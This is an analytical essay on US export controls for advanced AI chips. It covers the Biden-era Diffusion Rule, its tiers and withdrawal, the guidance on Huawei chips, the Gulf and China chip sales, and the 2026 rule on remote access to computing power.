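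Some supporters of strict controls were open about America's strategic rivalry with China. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, began its May 2025 comment to the Bureau of Industry and Security by calling that rivalry a race for military and economic supremacy that now centred on AI.

The embargo reading does not explain why BIS told Microsoft to keep half of its AI chips in the United States. A chip in Dublin is hardly more likely to end up in Shanghai than a chip in Texas. Gibson Dunn found no precedent for this location requirement in US export regulations and linked it to efforts to bring chip production to America. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) stated the aim: the United States should not offshore the technology, and the world's AI should run "on American rails". Heim's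 *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), written for the research organisation RAND, calls computing power a "strategic leverage point" for shaping how AI spreads.

This is industrial policy, at least in part, but a government can promote wide use of its technology and still pursue nonproliferation. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also encourages wide use of nuclear technology, and the United States eagerly sold reactors abroad. The treaty can do this because it separates civilian from military use and doesn't limit how many reactors a country may build for civilian purposes. The Diffusion Rule restricted some uses, such as unauthorised training of controlled models, but relied much more on how many chips a country had and who owned them. The cap would therefore have applied even to a Brazilian hospital group with entirely peaceful plans.

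Industrial policy is a poor explanation of the control on model weights. The control restricted some of the most valuable products that American companies might sell, and the rule's caps caused Nvidia to lose customers. BIS accepted those losses for security reasons. Most plausibly, different parts of the rule served different aims, and officials saw no conflict between those aims because they all favoured the United States.

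### Did the tiers follow alignment against China?

Oktay, a critic of the rule, argued in *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (*The Diplomat*) that it would divide the world into AI "haves" and "have nots" based on countries' willingness to align with the United States against China.

The rule's tiers correspond poorly to countries' relations with China. Lithuania was in the second tier, although it had let Taiwan open an office under its own name in 2021 and suffered a Chinese trade boycott for it. India, whose troops had fought Chinese troops on the border in 2020, was also in the second tier. Spain, which has had much warmer relations with Beijing, was in the first. According to Gibson Dunn, the second-tier countries were alike in that Washington believed they had not yet adopted American-style controls on chips and computing power.

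Oktay's description fits the security conditions for large data centres much better, because several of them concerned ties to China. Gibson Dunn expected these conditions to push second-tier countries towards the American position on China and, in time, towards American technology generally. A country could get into the first tier without opposing China, but its companies had to limit their ties to China to get large numbers of chips.

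### Which features rule out a recognised holder

China could not have been a recognised holder under this rule, mainly because nothing it did or built could change its status. Even with a higher cap or a more generous licensing officer, it would still have been an applicant. BIS was also the only judge of compliance. It claimed authority over closed models that Chinese companies trained in China on American chips, whereas a recognised nuclear power doesn't need another's permission to use what it has built.

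The restrictions on Chinese suppliers are just as hard to reconcile with that status. China sells reactors abroad under safeguards, as the nuclear treaty allows, but the Diffusion Rule barred Chinese cloud companies from becoming approved operators anywhere in the world.

The most basic obstacle to admitting China as an equal is the rule's aim of preserving an American lead. BIS set the company allowances in the second tier about a generation behind the frontier, and it intended China to get less than that. The United States would have had to give up this aim, whatever else it changed in the text.

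Other features of the rule look hostile to China but are incidental. The US has kept an arms embargo on China throughout China's membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a recognised nuclear-weapon state, so being on the embargo list does not in itself rule out a similar status for China in an AI regime. The thresholds, chip counts and rules for guarding weights are not specific to any country, and China could apply them to its own data centres. Even the charge of diversion depends on the refusal to sell, because the same chips arriving in Shanghai would have been ordinary trade if BIS had permitted exports to China.

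## Why was the rule withdrawn?

On 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to start complying, BIS announced that it would rescind the Diffusion Rule. In two sentences of a press release, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), BIS said the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements, and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Jeffery Kessler, the head of BIS, said the new administration rejected its predecessor's "ill-conceived and counterproductive AI policies".

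BIS did not estimate how much the rule would cost companies or harm diplomacy. The complaint about downgrading was fair for Poland or Portugal, whose companies had been able to import advanced chips without a licence. It was less fair for the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, whose companies had needed licences since 2023. The rule would have replaced their slow negotiations with standard terms.

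None of these reasons concerned the treatment of China. BIS tightened its policy on China in the same press release.

### Objections from companies, allies and senators

Chip companies attacked the rule as soon as the White House announced it in January. Nvidia called it "sweeping overreach", according to eeNews Europe's *Europe joins protests against Biden's AI chip sales restrictions*, and the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade body, protested too. Oracle, which runs cloud data centres, wanted the United States to "flood the zone" with American products, the Carnegie Endowment reports in *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). These companies stood to lose sales, though they would also have had to do the paperwork.

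The European Union objected to the rule's division of its members, which put ten in the first tier and 17 in the second, including Poland, Austria, Greece and the Baltic states. The EU is a single market, in which companies are supposed to operate on the same terms in every member state. Because the rule applied according to where a company had its headquarters, a Polish company operating in Berlin would have faced limits that German companies there would not.

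The European Commission responded on the day of the announcement with *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič*. The two commissioners called the EU "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk" and said they looked forward to working with the next administration. The foreign ministers of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania warned of "artificial divisions in the EU Single Market" in a statement published by the Lithuanian Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Members of the European Parliament raised the same objection with the Commission, according to the Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025). DIGITALEUROPE (2025), a trade association for technology companies, said the rule also treated NATO allies unequally.

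The practical harm to these countries would have taken time to appear. PISM, a Polish foreign policy institute, predicted in *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits* (2025) that Poland would notice little at first but could later find it harder to develop advanced models. Most of the anger was probably about being ranked below other countries. The Carnegie Endowment reported similar complaints from India and Israel, which it described as natural allies of the new administration.

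In April, seven Republican senators asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to withdraw the rule. They pointed out that only 18 countries had the easiest access to American technology and that Israel was not one of them (Freifeld, Reuters). They also wanted a replacement that would stop "Communist China from capturing the world market" (Office of Senator Wicker, *Wicker, Colleagues Send Letter Calling for Reform to Biden AI Diffusion Rule*). On 30 April, a group of House members wrote to ask Lutnick to withdraw the rule or change its basic structure (Office of Representative McCormick, 2025).

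The senators opposed the rule because they wanted to compete harder with China. They feared that countries unable to buy enough Nvidia chips would buy Huawei's instead, and that China would end up supplying much of the world. When news of the planned withdrawal came out on 7 May, Pete Ricketts, who had led the Senate letter, welcomed it and repeated the warning about China in a statement from the Office of Senator Ricketts (2025).

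### The case for keeping the rule

Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models, argued the opposite in its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It expected AI systems as capable as Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or 2027, and thought the first country to develop them would gain a decisive strategic advantage. If that was right, delaying China by even a few years would be very valuable, and the controls had to come first.

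Anthropic's best argument was about smuggling. When controls cover only certain countries, a smuggler can set up a shell company somewhere else. Under a worldwide licence requirement, BIS can examine any large order, wherever the buyer is. As an example, Anthropic said that prosecutors in a Singapore case had alleged that local companies arranged to pass $390 million worth of servers with Nvidia chips to DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer. Singapore was in the second tier, where the limit for buying without a licence was 1,700 H100s. Anthropic put the price of that many chips at about $40 million, so a single $390 million order would have been nearly ten times the limit.

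Another of its examples, a South Korean company that had sent 53,000 banned chips to China for $12 million, is much weaker. That is about $226 a chip, while an H100 cost over $23,000 at Anthropic's own prices, so these were very unlikely to be the chips the rule was aimed at. South Korea was also in the rule's first tier, where buyers needed little more than a certificate.

Anthropic also argued that a shortage of chips was holding China back. It quoted Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, as saying that Chinese companies needed twice the computing power to get the same results, and perhaps four times once differences in data efficiency were included. It also cited the research organisation Epoch AI, which found that since late 2021 American developers had increased the computation used in training about fivefold a year, and Chinese developers only threefold. At those rates, the gap between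 them would widen more than four and a half times over three years.

It is hard to say how much of this was due to export controls. The Chinese slowdown began almost a year before the first broad controls of October 2022, so the controls cannot have started it, though they may have prolonged it. Epoch described its estimate for one of the Chinese models as speculative.

Anthropic expected the effect to grow because the rule held China to a fixed level of chip performance while American chips kept improving. It cited a forecast that by 2027 training on the older permitted chips could cost ten times as much. Chinese chips were not catching up quickly. Huawei's Ascend 910C did about half as much computation per watt as Nvidia's GB200, and about four in five of Huawei's 910B chips had manufacturing defects. These production problems also bear on the senators' fear of losing the world market,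 since Huawei could hardly have supplied the second tier on a large scale in 2025, though it might have done so later.

In the comment, Anthropic also said it expected America's share of AI data centres to fall if foreign governments offered cheap energy and large subsidies, as the country's share of world semiconductor production had fallen from 40 per cent in 1990 to 12 per cent. Chips and electrical equipment were too scarce for companies to build everywhere at once, so each large foreign project could delay an American one. Anthropic was itself competing for those chips and would have gained from a rule that kept more of them in the United States.

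Anthropic wanted BIS to keep the rule in force while revising it, because it expected Chinese companies to stockpile chips during any pause. They had ordered $16 billion worth of Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market, before Washington restricted it. Anthropic also suggested that second-tier countries with good security be able to move up, that BIS lower the limit on small orders, and that Congress give BIS more money for enforcement.

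The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, supported the rule's security aims with more reservations. In *Five Objectives to Guide U.S. AI Diffusion* (2025), it asked the administration to pursue these aims whether or not it kept the rule:

- preserve the American lead in computing power;
- stop chip smuggling to China;
- prevent competitors from overtaking the United States, while letting small quantities of chips spread easily;
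- prevent adversaries from training frontier models on rented chips;
- promote American AI products abroad.

CNAS added the last aim because the rule's complexity had worried many partners, and CNAS thought restrictions alone would not win them over. It also warned against writing rules that BIS could not enforce. Under the third aim, it wanted to keep something like caps on the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which it thought could leapfrog the United States. This is closer to ordinary nonproliferation than most of what BIS said about China, because the purpose was to keep new countries from becoming leading holders of the technology.

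On 31 July 2025, after the rule was withdrawn, senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, asked the administration to bring back its provisions against moving AI infrastructure abroad and misusing exported chips, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Senators Call for Keeping Certain Parts of AI Diffusion Rule* (2025).

### Why Carnegie still favoured tiers

Five days before the announcement, the Carnegie Endowment compared four policies the administration might adopt. It judged them by how well they balanced control of the technology, promotion of American exports, and leverage over other governments.

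| Policy | What Washington would do | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Country tiers | Sell freely to close allies, set conditions for a large middle group, and refuse arms-embargoed countries | Complicated to write and run |
| American monopoly | Restrict exports to every country, including allies | American companies lose foreign markets, and allies stop cooperating on China |
| Repeal without replacement | Return to the controls of 2024, or drop all controls outside the arms-embargoed group | Smuggling continues, and data centres move abroad |
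| Bilateral deals | Require licences everywhere, then relax the rules for countries that make concessions | Too few officials to negotiate dozens of deals |

Carnegie thought the monopoly policy would backfire. The United States was short of electricity for new data centres, so its companies needed sites in countries such as Canada, Australia and Norway. Japan and the Netherlands, which make essential chipmaking machines, might respond to a chip ban by relaxing their own controls on China, which would help Chinese chipmakers catch up faster.

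Repeal would be easier, but Carnegie expected smugglers to adapt. BIS had extended controls to the Middle East and Central Asia in 2023, partly to stop diversion to China, and smuggling had since appeared in Southeast Asia. If BIS restricted Malaysia and Thailand next, smuggling might move to India or Latin America. Carnegie thought that if officials eventually tired of pursuing it, they might return to something like the rule's tiers.

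Bilateral deals suited President Trump's way of negotiating, and Carnegie supported hard bargaining with the Gulf states in particular. But it objected, mainly on practical grounds, to relying on such deals without general rules. Four government departments can review a licence application and argue over its conditions, and a dispute can in theory reach the president. Without general rules, officials facing thousands of applications might approve almost nothing. Tiers would also create a lot of work, but caps and presumptions would let officials decide most cases without a fresh debate.

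Carnegie did not want to keep the rule as it was. It proposed these changes:

- Admit the whole EU, Israel, Switzerland and Iceland to the favoured group.
- Tell other countries openly that they could earn a place in it.
- Give India a higher cap.
- Drop the rule that a cloud company could put no more than 7 per cent of its AI computing power in any one second-tier country.
- Cut the small-order limit from 1,700 H100s to about 300, then double it each year for three years.

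The last change would have made smuggling through shell companies harder at first, but the limit would have risen to 2,400 after three years. Carnegie meant the increases to keep pace with improvements in chips.

These changes would have met most of the European and Israeli objections while keeping the tiers. The government could therefore have addressed its own complaint about "second-tier status" by moving countries to a better tier. It withdrew the whole rule instead, which suggests that the burden on companies, or dislike of the previous administration's policy, was also an important reason.

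None of the four policies would have allowed ordinary chip sales to China. Even the loosest version of repeal kept the controls on countries under arms embargoes. Carnegie, Anthropic and the Republican senators disagreed about how to treat Poland, India and the Gulf, but they all assumed China would remain excluded.

### The new guidance on China

BIS published three guidance documents with the announcement. They explained how BIS would apply existing regulations and did not create new ones. Such guidance can change what companies do as much as a new regulation would if the penalties are severe enough.

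*Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) listed 11 warning signs of diversion for exporters. One was a customer that had never bought advanced chips before October 2022, when the first broad controls on China began. Others were a large order to a home address and a data centre that could not confirm it had enough power and cooling for the chips. The guidance also warned about cloud companies that could not confirm that none of their users were headquartered in China. BIS advised exporters to look more closely at data centres of 10 megawatts or more, enough to run roughly 7,000 H100s.

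BIS justified all this by quoting its own October 2022 rule on China's military use of advanced chips. The new administration had rejected the previous administration's policy towards the second tier but repeated that administration's description of China word for word.

The second document, *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), dealt with training AI models for companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. A supplier might need a licence if it knew that a data centre would use its chips to train such a model, and that the model was for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The same applied to an American who helped with the training. BIS could also put a foreign company on the Entity List for this kind of work "even where no violation of the EAR occurs". (The EAR are the Export Administration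 Regulations.)

The policy statement applied to models of any size but only for certain uses, whereas the Diffusion Rule had restricted training on rented chips only for closed models above 10^26 operations, whatever their purpose. An ordinary Chinese company could still rent chips abroad to train a commercial model, although its supplier now had more reason to worry about who would use the model. The press release also warned about inference for Chinese models, but the policy statement covered only training.

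The third document was about chips that China made itself. *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) named Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. General Prohibition 10 forbids anyone to buy, sell, use, store or finance a controlled item if they know that someone has broken, or is about to break, US export law in connection with it. BIS applied it to Huawei's chips in four steps:

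1. The chips were probably designed with American software or made with equipment based on American technology, so US law covers them under the foreign direct product rule.
2. Huawei therefore needed a licence to send its designs to a factory, and the factory needed one to send back the finished chips.
3. They probably did not have these licences, so making the chips probably broke US law.
4. Anyone who uses the chips, in any country, therefore risks breaking it too.

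Under US export law, a person who is aware of a "high probability" that something is true counts as knowing it. BIS used that phrase twice in the guidance, which made it hard for a company to claim that it had not known. A buyer could protect itself by confirming with its supplier that the licences existed, and BIS allowed companies to obtain a chip solely to test what it could do. Otherwise, the penalties could include fines, loss of export privileges and prison.

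The Diffusion Rule had required approved data centres to stop depending on Huawei equipment. The new guidance warned companies worldwide against using Huawei's most advanced AI chips, including Chinese companies in China. BIS could do little to stop the chips being used in China, but it had much more influence over, for example, a Malaysian data centre operator that was considering Huawei and also wanted to keep buying from Nvidia.

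### From "violates" to "risks"

In its first press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was blunter than in the guidance. It stated that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violated US export controls, as Bloomberg Law's *US Warns That Using Huawei AI Chip 'Anywhere' Breaks Its Rules* (2025) reported the same day. BIS then replaced the release with a version in which it said only that it was alerting industry to "the risks of using" advanced Chinese chips. *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025), from the law firm Akin, dates the new version to 16 May, although the release is still dated 13 May.

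The second wording was more accurate because not every use was a violation. Whether a user breaks the law depends on how the chip was made and what the user knows. But the change made little difference to companies, because BIS kept the guidance and its list of Huawei chips, as Export Compliance Daily's *China Threatens 'Legal' Action on Firms Complying With US Guidance* (2025) noted. The law firm Crowell & Moring advised clients in *U.S. Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* that the guidance effectively banned both Americans and foreigners from using, selling or servicing the chips. Beijing also thought the substance was unchanged, according to CGTN's *China urges U.S. to correct discriminatory chip export guidance* (2025).

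### Unenforced but still in the regulations

In May 2025, BIS said only that it planned to remove the Diffusion Rule from the regulations, which still required publishing a notice in the Federal Register. It also promised a replacement rule, but did not say when it would come or what it would contain.

The law firm Baker McKenzie told exporters that the regulations were unchanged on paper, but that the controls from before January 2025 appeared to apply in practice because BIS had instructed its staff not to enforce the rule. Under those controls, advanced chips needed a licence only for certain groups of countries, and for companies headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, wherever they operated. The firm said the control on model weights had "effectively been removed".

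In June 2025, an American supplier shipping 5,000 H100s to a Polish company would have needed a licence under the text of the rule, but BIS had said it would not act against suppliers that shipped without one. If the buyer was in Shanghai, or was a Chinese company's subsidiary in Warsaw, the supplier would also have needed a licence under the older controls, and BIS would almost certainly have refused to grant one.

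Deciding not to enforce a rule gives exporters less security than repealing it. BIS could have reversed that decision without a new rulemaking, and a later administration might in principle have pursued shipments made in the meantime. A court would probably have had little sympathy with such a case, because BIS had publicly told exporters it would not enforce the rule. Still, a company planning a data centre that would take years to build could not be sure which rules it would face. This uncertainty lasted about 18 months, until BIS removed most of the rule's text in November 2026.

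## How have US controls treated China since then?

Before BIS replaced the Diffusion Rule, the administration made separate decisions about chips for the Gulf, chips for China and foreign access to American AI models. The administration first made it easier for Chinese companies to buy some advanced chips, then made it harder for them to rent chips abroad.

### Agreements with the Gulf states

On 15 May 2025, two days after BIS announced the withdrawal, President Trump launched plans in Abu Dhabi for a five-gigawatt AI campus. G42 would build it and run it with American partners, and the Emirati government promised stronger protections against diversion. In November, the Commerce Department approved exports of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each to G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company, if they met security and reporting conditions.

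At about 54,000 TPP per chip, 35,000 chips come to 1,890 million TPP. The Diffusion Rule would have allowed one approved company in a second-tier country 1,899 million TPP in early 2026. The closeness of the two figures is probably a coincidence, but it suggests that the Gulf companies did not, at first, get much more by bargaining than they would have under the rule.

In July 2026, BIS amended its regulations to give the United Arab Emirates better terms. Most shipments of advanced chips there still need a licence, but BIS presumes approval, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), a law firm's alert. No licence is needed if the recipient and all the end users are on BIS's list of approved companies. China gained nothing from the change, and the security conditions were largely meant to keep the chips from ending up there.

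### Selling chips to China

The US government stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 to China in April 2025 but reversed that decision in July. In August, Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from such sales. In December, Trump said that Nvidia could also sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25 per cent going to the government. By TPP, BIS's measure of chip performance, the H200 is about as powerful as the H100 and nearly seven times as powerful as the H20.

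BIS changed its regulations to match on 15 January 2026, a year to the day after it published the Diffusion Rule, replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips within two technical limits. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) gives these as a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is well within both. AMD's MI325X only just qualifies, with a TPP of 20,919, so BIS may have chosen the TPP limit with that chip in mind. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000 and remains under the presumption of denial.

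The rule's text in the Federal Register (2026) attaches several conditions to these sales:

- The exporter must certify that making chips for China will not take production capacity away from American customers.
- Shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed 50 per cent of the number shipped for use in the United States.
- The chips may not go to military or other prohibited users.
- The buyer must screen its own customers, to keep prohibited users from reaching the chips remotely.
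- An independent laboratory must check every shipment before it leaves the United States.

Another restriction, described by the law firm Pillsbury, helps explain the last condition. Case-by-case review covers only exports from the United States, so an H200 made in Taiwan has to enter the United States before it can go to China. BIS still presumes denial for direct shipments. Gibson Dunn's *Trump Administration New Tariffs on and Export Licensing Requirements for Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) discusses the rule together with new chip tariffs, and routing the chips through the United States lets the government collect its 25 per cent as an import duty.

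The 50 per cent limit could be very generous. If Nvidia had shipped one million H200s to American customers, it could apply to send 500,000 to China, ten times the basic allocation that the Diffusion Rule gave each second-tier country. BIS could still refuse any application, and deliveries were slow to start. Nvidia said in late February that Washington had approved small amounts of H200s for Chinese customers, but that it had earned nothing from them yet and did not know whether Beijing would let the chips in.

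Unlike the Diffusion Rule, the January rule let a Chinese company improve its chances of buying chips behind the frontier by accepting safeguards, such as screening remote users and avoiding military customers. This was closer than the old embargo to how nonproliferation rules treat a buyer. But the rule was also a commercial bargain, because the production and volume conditions protected American customers and the 25 per cent was a source of revenue.

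### A withdrawn draft and two controlled models

In early 2026, the administration also drafted a rule that would have graded licences by cluster size, the number of chips a buyer wanted to run together. The draft kept an idea from the Diffusion Rule, which had also treated small and large orders differently. The administration withdrew the draft in March.

In June, a government directive required all foreign people and companies to have a licence for two Anthropic models, so a British bank needed one just as a Chinese bank did. The Diffusion Rule's control on model weights, by contrast, had fallen mainly on companies outside the first tier. For the two Anthropic models, the directive came close to the "American monopoly" that Carnegie had warned against a year earlier.

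BIS also clarified its position on chips that month. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* reports that exporters still needed a licence to supply Chinese subsidiaries outside China, despite the promise not to enforce the Diffusion Rule, because the licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies was older than that rule.

### The remote access rule

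None of these measures dealt with renting chips. The National Law Review reports that as BIS tightened its controls on sales to China, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of American AI chips, because companies there were building data centres to serve Chinese customers. Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal article, cites an October 2026 estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that remote access provided 24 per cent of China's AI computing power and smuggling 22 per cent. The smuggling figure in particular is hard to check. Some companies may have been selling remote access on a large scale. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) names Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company suspected of selling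 Chinese companies remote access to American chips.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule restricting remote access to advanced AI chips on 15 November 2026, and it took effect four days later. The agency's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. BIS normally writes its own rules. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets this wording as a sign that government departments disagreed about whether to issue this one.

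The main provision is a new licence requirement in section 744.24 of the export regulations. It applies when a supplier knows that chips are going to a data centre outside the United States that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in an arms-embargoed country or Macau. The Bureau of Industry and Security promises in the rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), to review applications case by case, and it allows no licence exceptions.

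The National Law Review calculates that 758 H100s or 334 of the newer B200s would cross the threshold. WilmerHale calls the threshold "notably low" and points out that the Diffusion Rule let a company buy more than twice as much without a licence. But the old limit applied to what a buyer imported in a year, while the new one applies to how much computing power Chinese customers can use at any one time.

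BIS says it wants to prevent Chinese companies from using American chips to train or run advanced models. The threshold of 758 H100s is far too low to be aimed only at training. At 40 per cent of peak speed, that many chips would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, the Diffusion Rule's threshold for models. But they could run an existing model for a large number of users, which seems a likelier reason for setting the chip threshold so low.

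BIS counts "linked data centers" together if they share work over a network, whether the link is physical or digital, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by dividing a customer's chips between two of them. WilmerHale's account also suggests that BIS adds up the access of all the Chinese companies at a site, so two Chinese tenants with 400 H100s each would be over the limit.

Chinese companies also cannot avoid the licence requirement by renting chips through another company. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that the requirement covers computing power used to train or supply models for Chinese companies. If a Singapore company rents chips to train a model for Alibaba, the data centre has to treat that as access for Alibaba.

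An exemption covers "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content to users. The data centre must provide the computing power for that purpose only, and the exporter must report the arrangement to BIS. TikTok's owner ByteDance could therefore rent chips to choose which video to show next, but not to generate videos. This limit will be hard to enforce, because ByteDance and Alibaba build advanced AI models as well as running shops and video apps, as Mint notes.

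The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States. A Chinese company could therefore rent 5,000 H100s in Virginia without triggering it, while an American company would need a licence to rent the same chips to the same customer in Malaysia. The National Law Review explains that chips installed in America have not left the country, so there is no export for BIS to control.

### Knowing the customer's customer

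The Diffusion Rule required data centre companies to disclose their customers if they wanted validated status. BIS now expects customer checks whenever a supplier sells advanced chips to a foreign data centre. For a server maker selling to a company in Thailand, the process would be roughly this:

1. The server maker asks the Thai company how it screens its customers.
2. The answer must cover whether anyone in China or another listed country owns or controls a customer, directly or indirectly.
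3. If more than 12 million TPP will go to such customers, the server maker needs a licence.
4. If the Thai company will not or cannot answer, BIS presumes that the server maker knows of a violation unless it can resolve the doubt before selling.
5. If no licence is necessary, the server maker must still warn the Thai company that it will need one if its use of the chips later changes.

BIS considers who owns and controls a customer as well as where it has its headquarters. It wants to prevent a Chinese company from moving its AI business into a new company in Singapore and renting chips through that. Holland & Knight read this as an expansive view of what counts as an ultimate parent. It could leave a Singapore start-up with a large Chinese investor unsure whether the controls apply to it.

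### Existing tenants and legal authority

The rule also applies to chips that are already abroad. If a data centre begins to rent more than the threshold to Chinese companies, BIS treats the change of use as a "transfer (in-country)", even though the chips have not moved. The operator needs a licence whether or not it imported the chips. Operators already renting above the threshold to Chinese companies have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or face "future export restrictions". Legal 500's alert points out that BIS has not explained what happens to an operator that applies on time but does not receive a licence within the 90 days.

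Some data-centre operators may already have broken US export rules. Since 2023, BIS has required a licence to export advanced chips "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, even if the chips go to another country. BIS now says that this requirement always covered chips in a data centre where a Chinese company was the main remote user, with more than 50 per cent of the computing power. It advises companies that broke the requirement to disclose the violation voluntarily.

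BIS concluded in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not subject to the export regulations, and repeated this in 2014, according to Legal 500's law firm alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Anyone who relied on that advice would not have expected BIS's new claims about past deployments, which Morrison Foerster calls "contestable" and the National Law Review treats as a retroactive ban.

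WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the authority for every part of the rule. The Export Control Reform Act gives BIS power over exports, but a data centre that rents out computing power does not send its customer any chip, software or technology. BIS had urged Congress to extend its authority to remote access by passing the Remote Access Security Act. The bill has not become law, and it is awkward for BIS to claim a power it had recently asked Congress to provide.

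BIS has a reasonable reply for new shipments, since it has long restricted what buyers may do with the goods they import. Its case is weaker for chips that a company bought lawfully years ago. A court may never settle the question, because Congress has exempted most export control decisions from ordinary judicial review and a Malaysian operator that depends on Nvidia would risk a lot by suing.

### The five countries and the Emirates

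BIS also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them, because it considers the risk of diversion there unusually high. Recipients with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to this list after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026).

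The United Arab Emirates keeps the terms it received in July. Its approved companies can still import without a licence, although the controls on renting to Chinese customers apply to them too.

The rule also deals with chips that Chinese companies design and have made at foreign factories. BIS removed some of the ways a factory could show that such a chip fell outside the controls. Companies in friendly countries also face a new licence requirement. Holland & Knight expect immediate disruption for Israeli chip designers that BIS has not already approved.

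### What BIS removed

The new rule removed the worldwide licence requirement, the control on model weights, the exceptions for first-tier buyers and small orders, and the validated end user programme for data centres. In late August 2026, CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces US trade regulations, still showed the Diffusion Rule's instructions for the national caps.

For most countries, this brought the written law back in line with what BIS had been enforcing since May 2025. China gained a little, because BIS no longer claims control over large closed models that Chinese companies train on American chips. But providers may now need a licence before they can rent the chips to these companies.

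### One Malaysian data centre under both rules

Suppose a Malaysian-owned company wants to import 10,000 H100s in 2026 and rent 2,000 of them to a Chinese online retailer. The retailer has no military ties. It wants to run a shopping chatbot and train some modest language models.

If BIS had enforced the Diffusion Rule, the Malaysian company would have needed a licence for the chips. The chips would have used a fifth of Malaysia's national cap, and BIS would have presumed approval if that much of the cap remained. The company would then have had to ask whether the retailer planned to train a controlled model. The answer would almost certainly have been no, because 2,000 H100s would take about four years to reach the threshold of 10^26 operations. BIS might have added conditions to the licence, but the rule itself did not require a separate licence for the rental.

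Under the new rule, the Malaysian company also needs a licence for the chips, this time because Malaysia is one of the five countries. The rule sets no national cap. The rental is a second reason the company needs a licence, because 2,000 H100s have a TPP of about 32 million, well over the threshold. The company could rent the retailer 757 H100s without one, if it had no other Chinese customers and its supplier was satisfied with its checks.

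| | Diffusion Rule, if enforced | Remote access rule |
|---|---|---|
| Importing 10,000 H100s | Licence, with approval presumed under the national cap | Licence, with no national cap |
| Renting 2,000 to the Chinese retailer | No separate licence for inference or small training runs | Licence, reviewed case by case |
| Renting 6,000 to the retailer | As above, though BIS might have suspected a Chinese-controlled project | Licence, and BIS would say the 2023 control applied too |
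| Training a closed model above 10^26 operations and sending it to China | Licence for the weights, with denial presumed | No licence for the weights, but one for the computing power |
| American company importing the chips | Licence under the cap, or universal validated status | No licence to import, but one to rent 2,000 to the retailer |

The new rule is less strict than the Diffusion Rule about how many chips Malaysia can have, but much stricter about renting them to Chinese customers. The Diffusion Rule would have allowed most ordinary rentals, so its withdrawal only partly explains the rental boom that Mint attributes to it.

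Mint reports that operators in the region expect licences for Chinese tenants to be hard to get, although BIS has promised only to consider each case. The Malaysian arm of Damac, a Dubai company that provides infrastructure for Alibaba, pulled out of a $49 million land deal the day after the rule took effect. Aolani, a Singapore cloud company whose major Chinese customer is ByteDance, wants American companies to make up at least 70 per cent of its client base by mid-2027. Some of the chips may therefore pass from Chinese tenants to American ones.

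Others may be smuggled into China, particularly by small operators that had only Chinese customers. BIS had only eight export control officers worldwide in 2025. It expects to have 20 by the end of 2026, and perhaps 65 a year later if Congress provides the money. Even with more officers, inspectors can be deceived. Prosecutors allege that one company sent real servers to China, then showed an officer dummy servers carrying stickers from the real ones.

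### Did the tiers disappear?

BIS abolished the three lists but still sorts countries and companies into groups. Most countries can import advanced chips without a licence, including Poland and Switzerland, which the Diffusion Rule had put in the second tier. Legal 500's alert counts about 45 countries that still need one. Roughly half of those are under arms embargoes, which leaves a middle group of about 20 countries, compared with about 150 under the Diffusion Rule. The Emirates are in that group but have special terms.

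A country can also move between groups. BIS threatens governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and with "downgrading the country's status in the U.S. export control regime". The May 2025 press release had condemned the Diffusion Rule for downgrading countries in much the same way, but BIS now presents a lower status as a response to diversion rather than a default.

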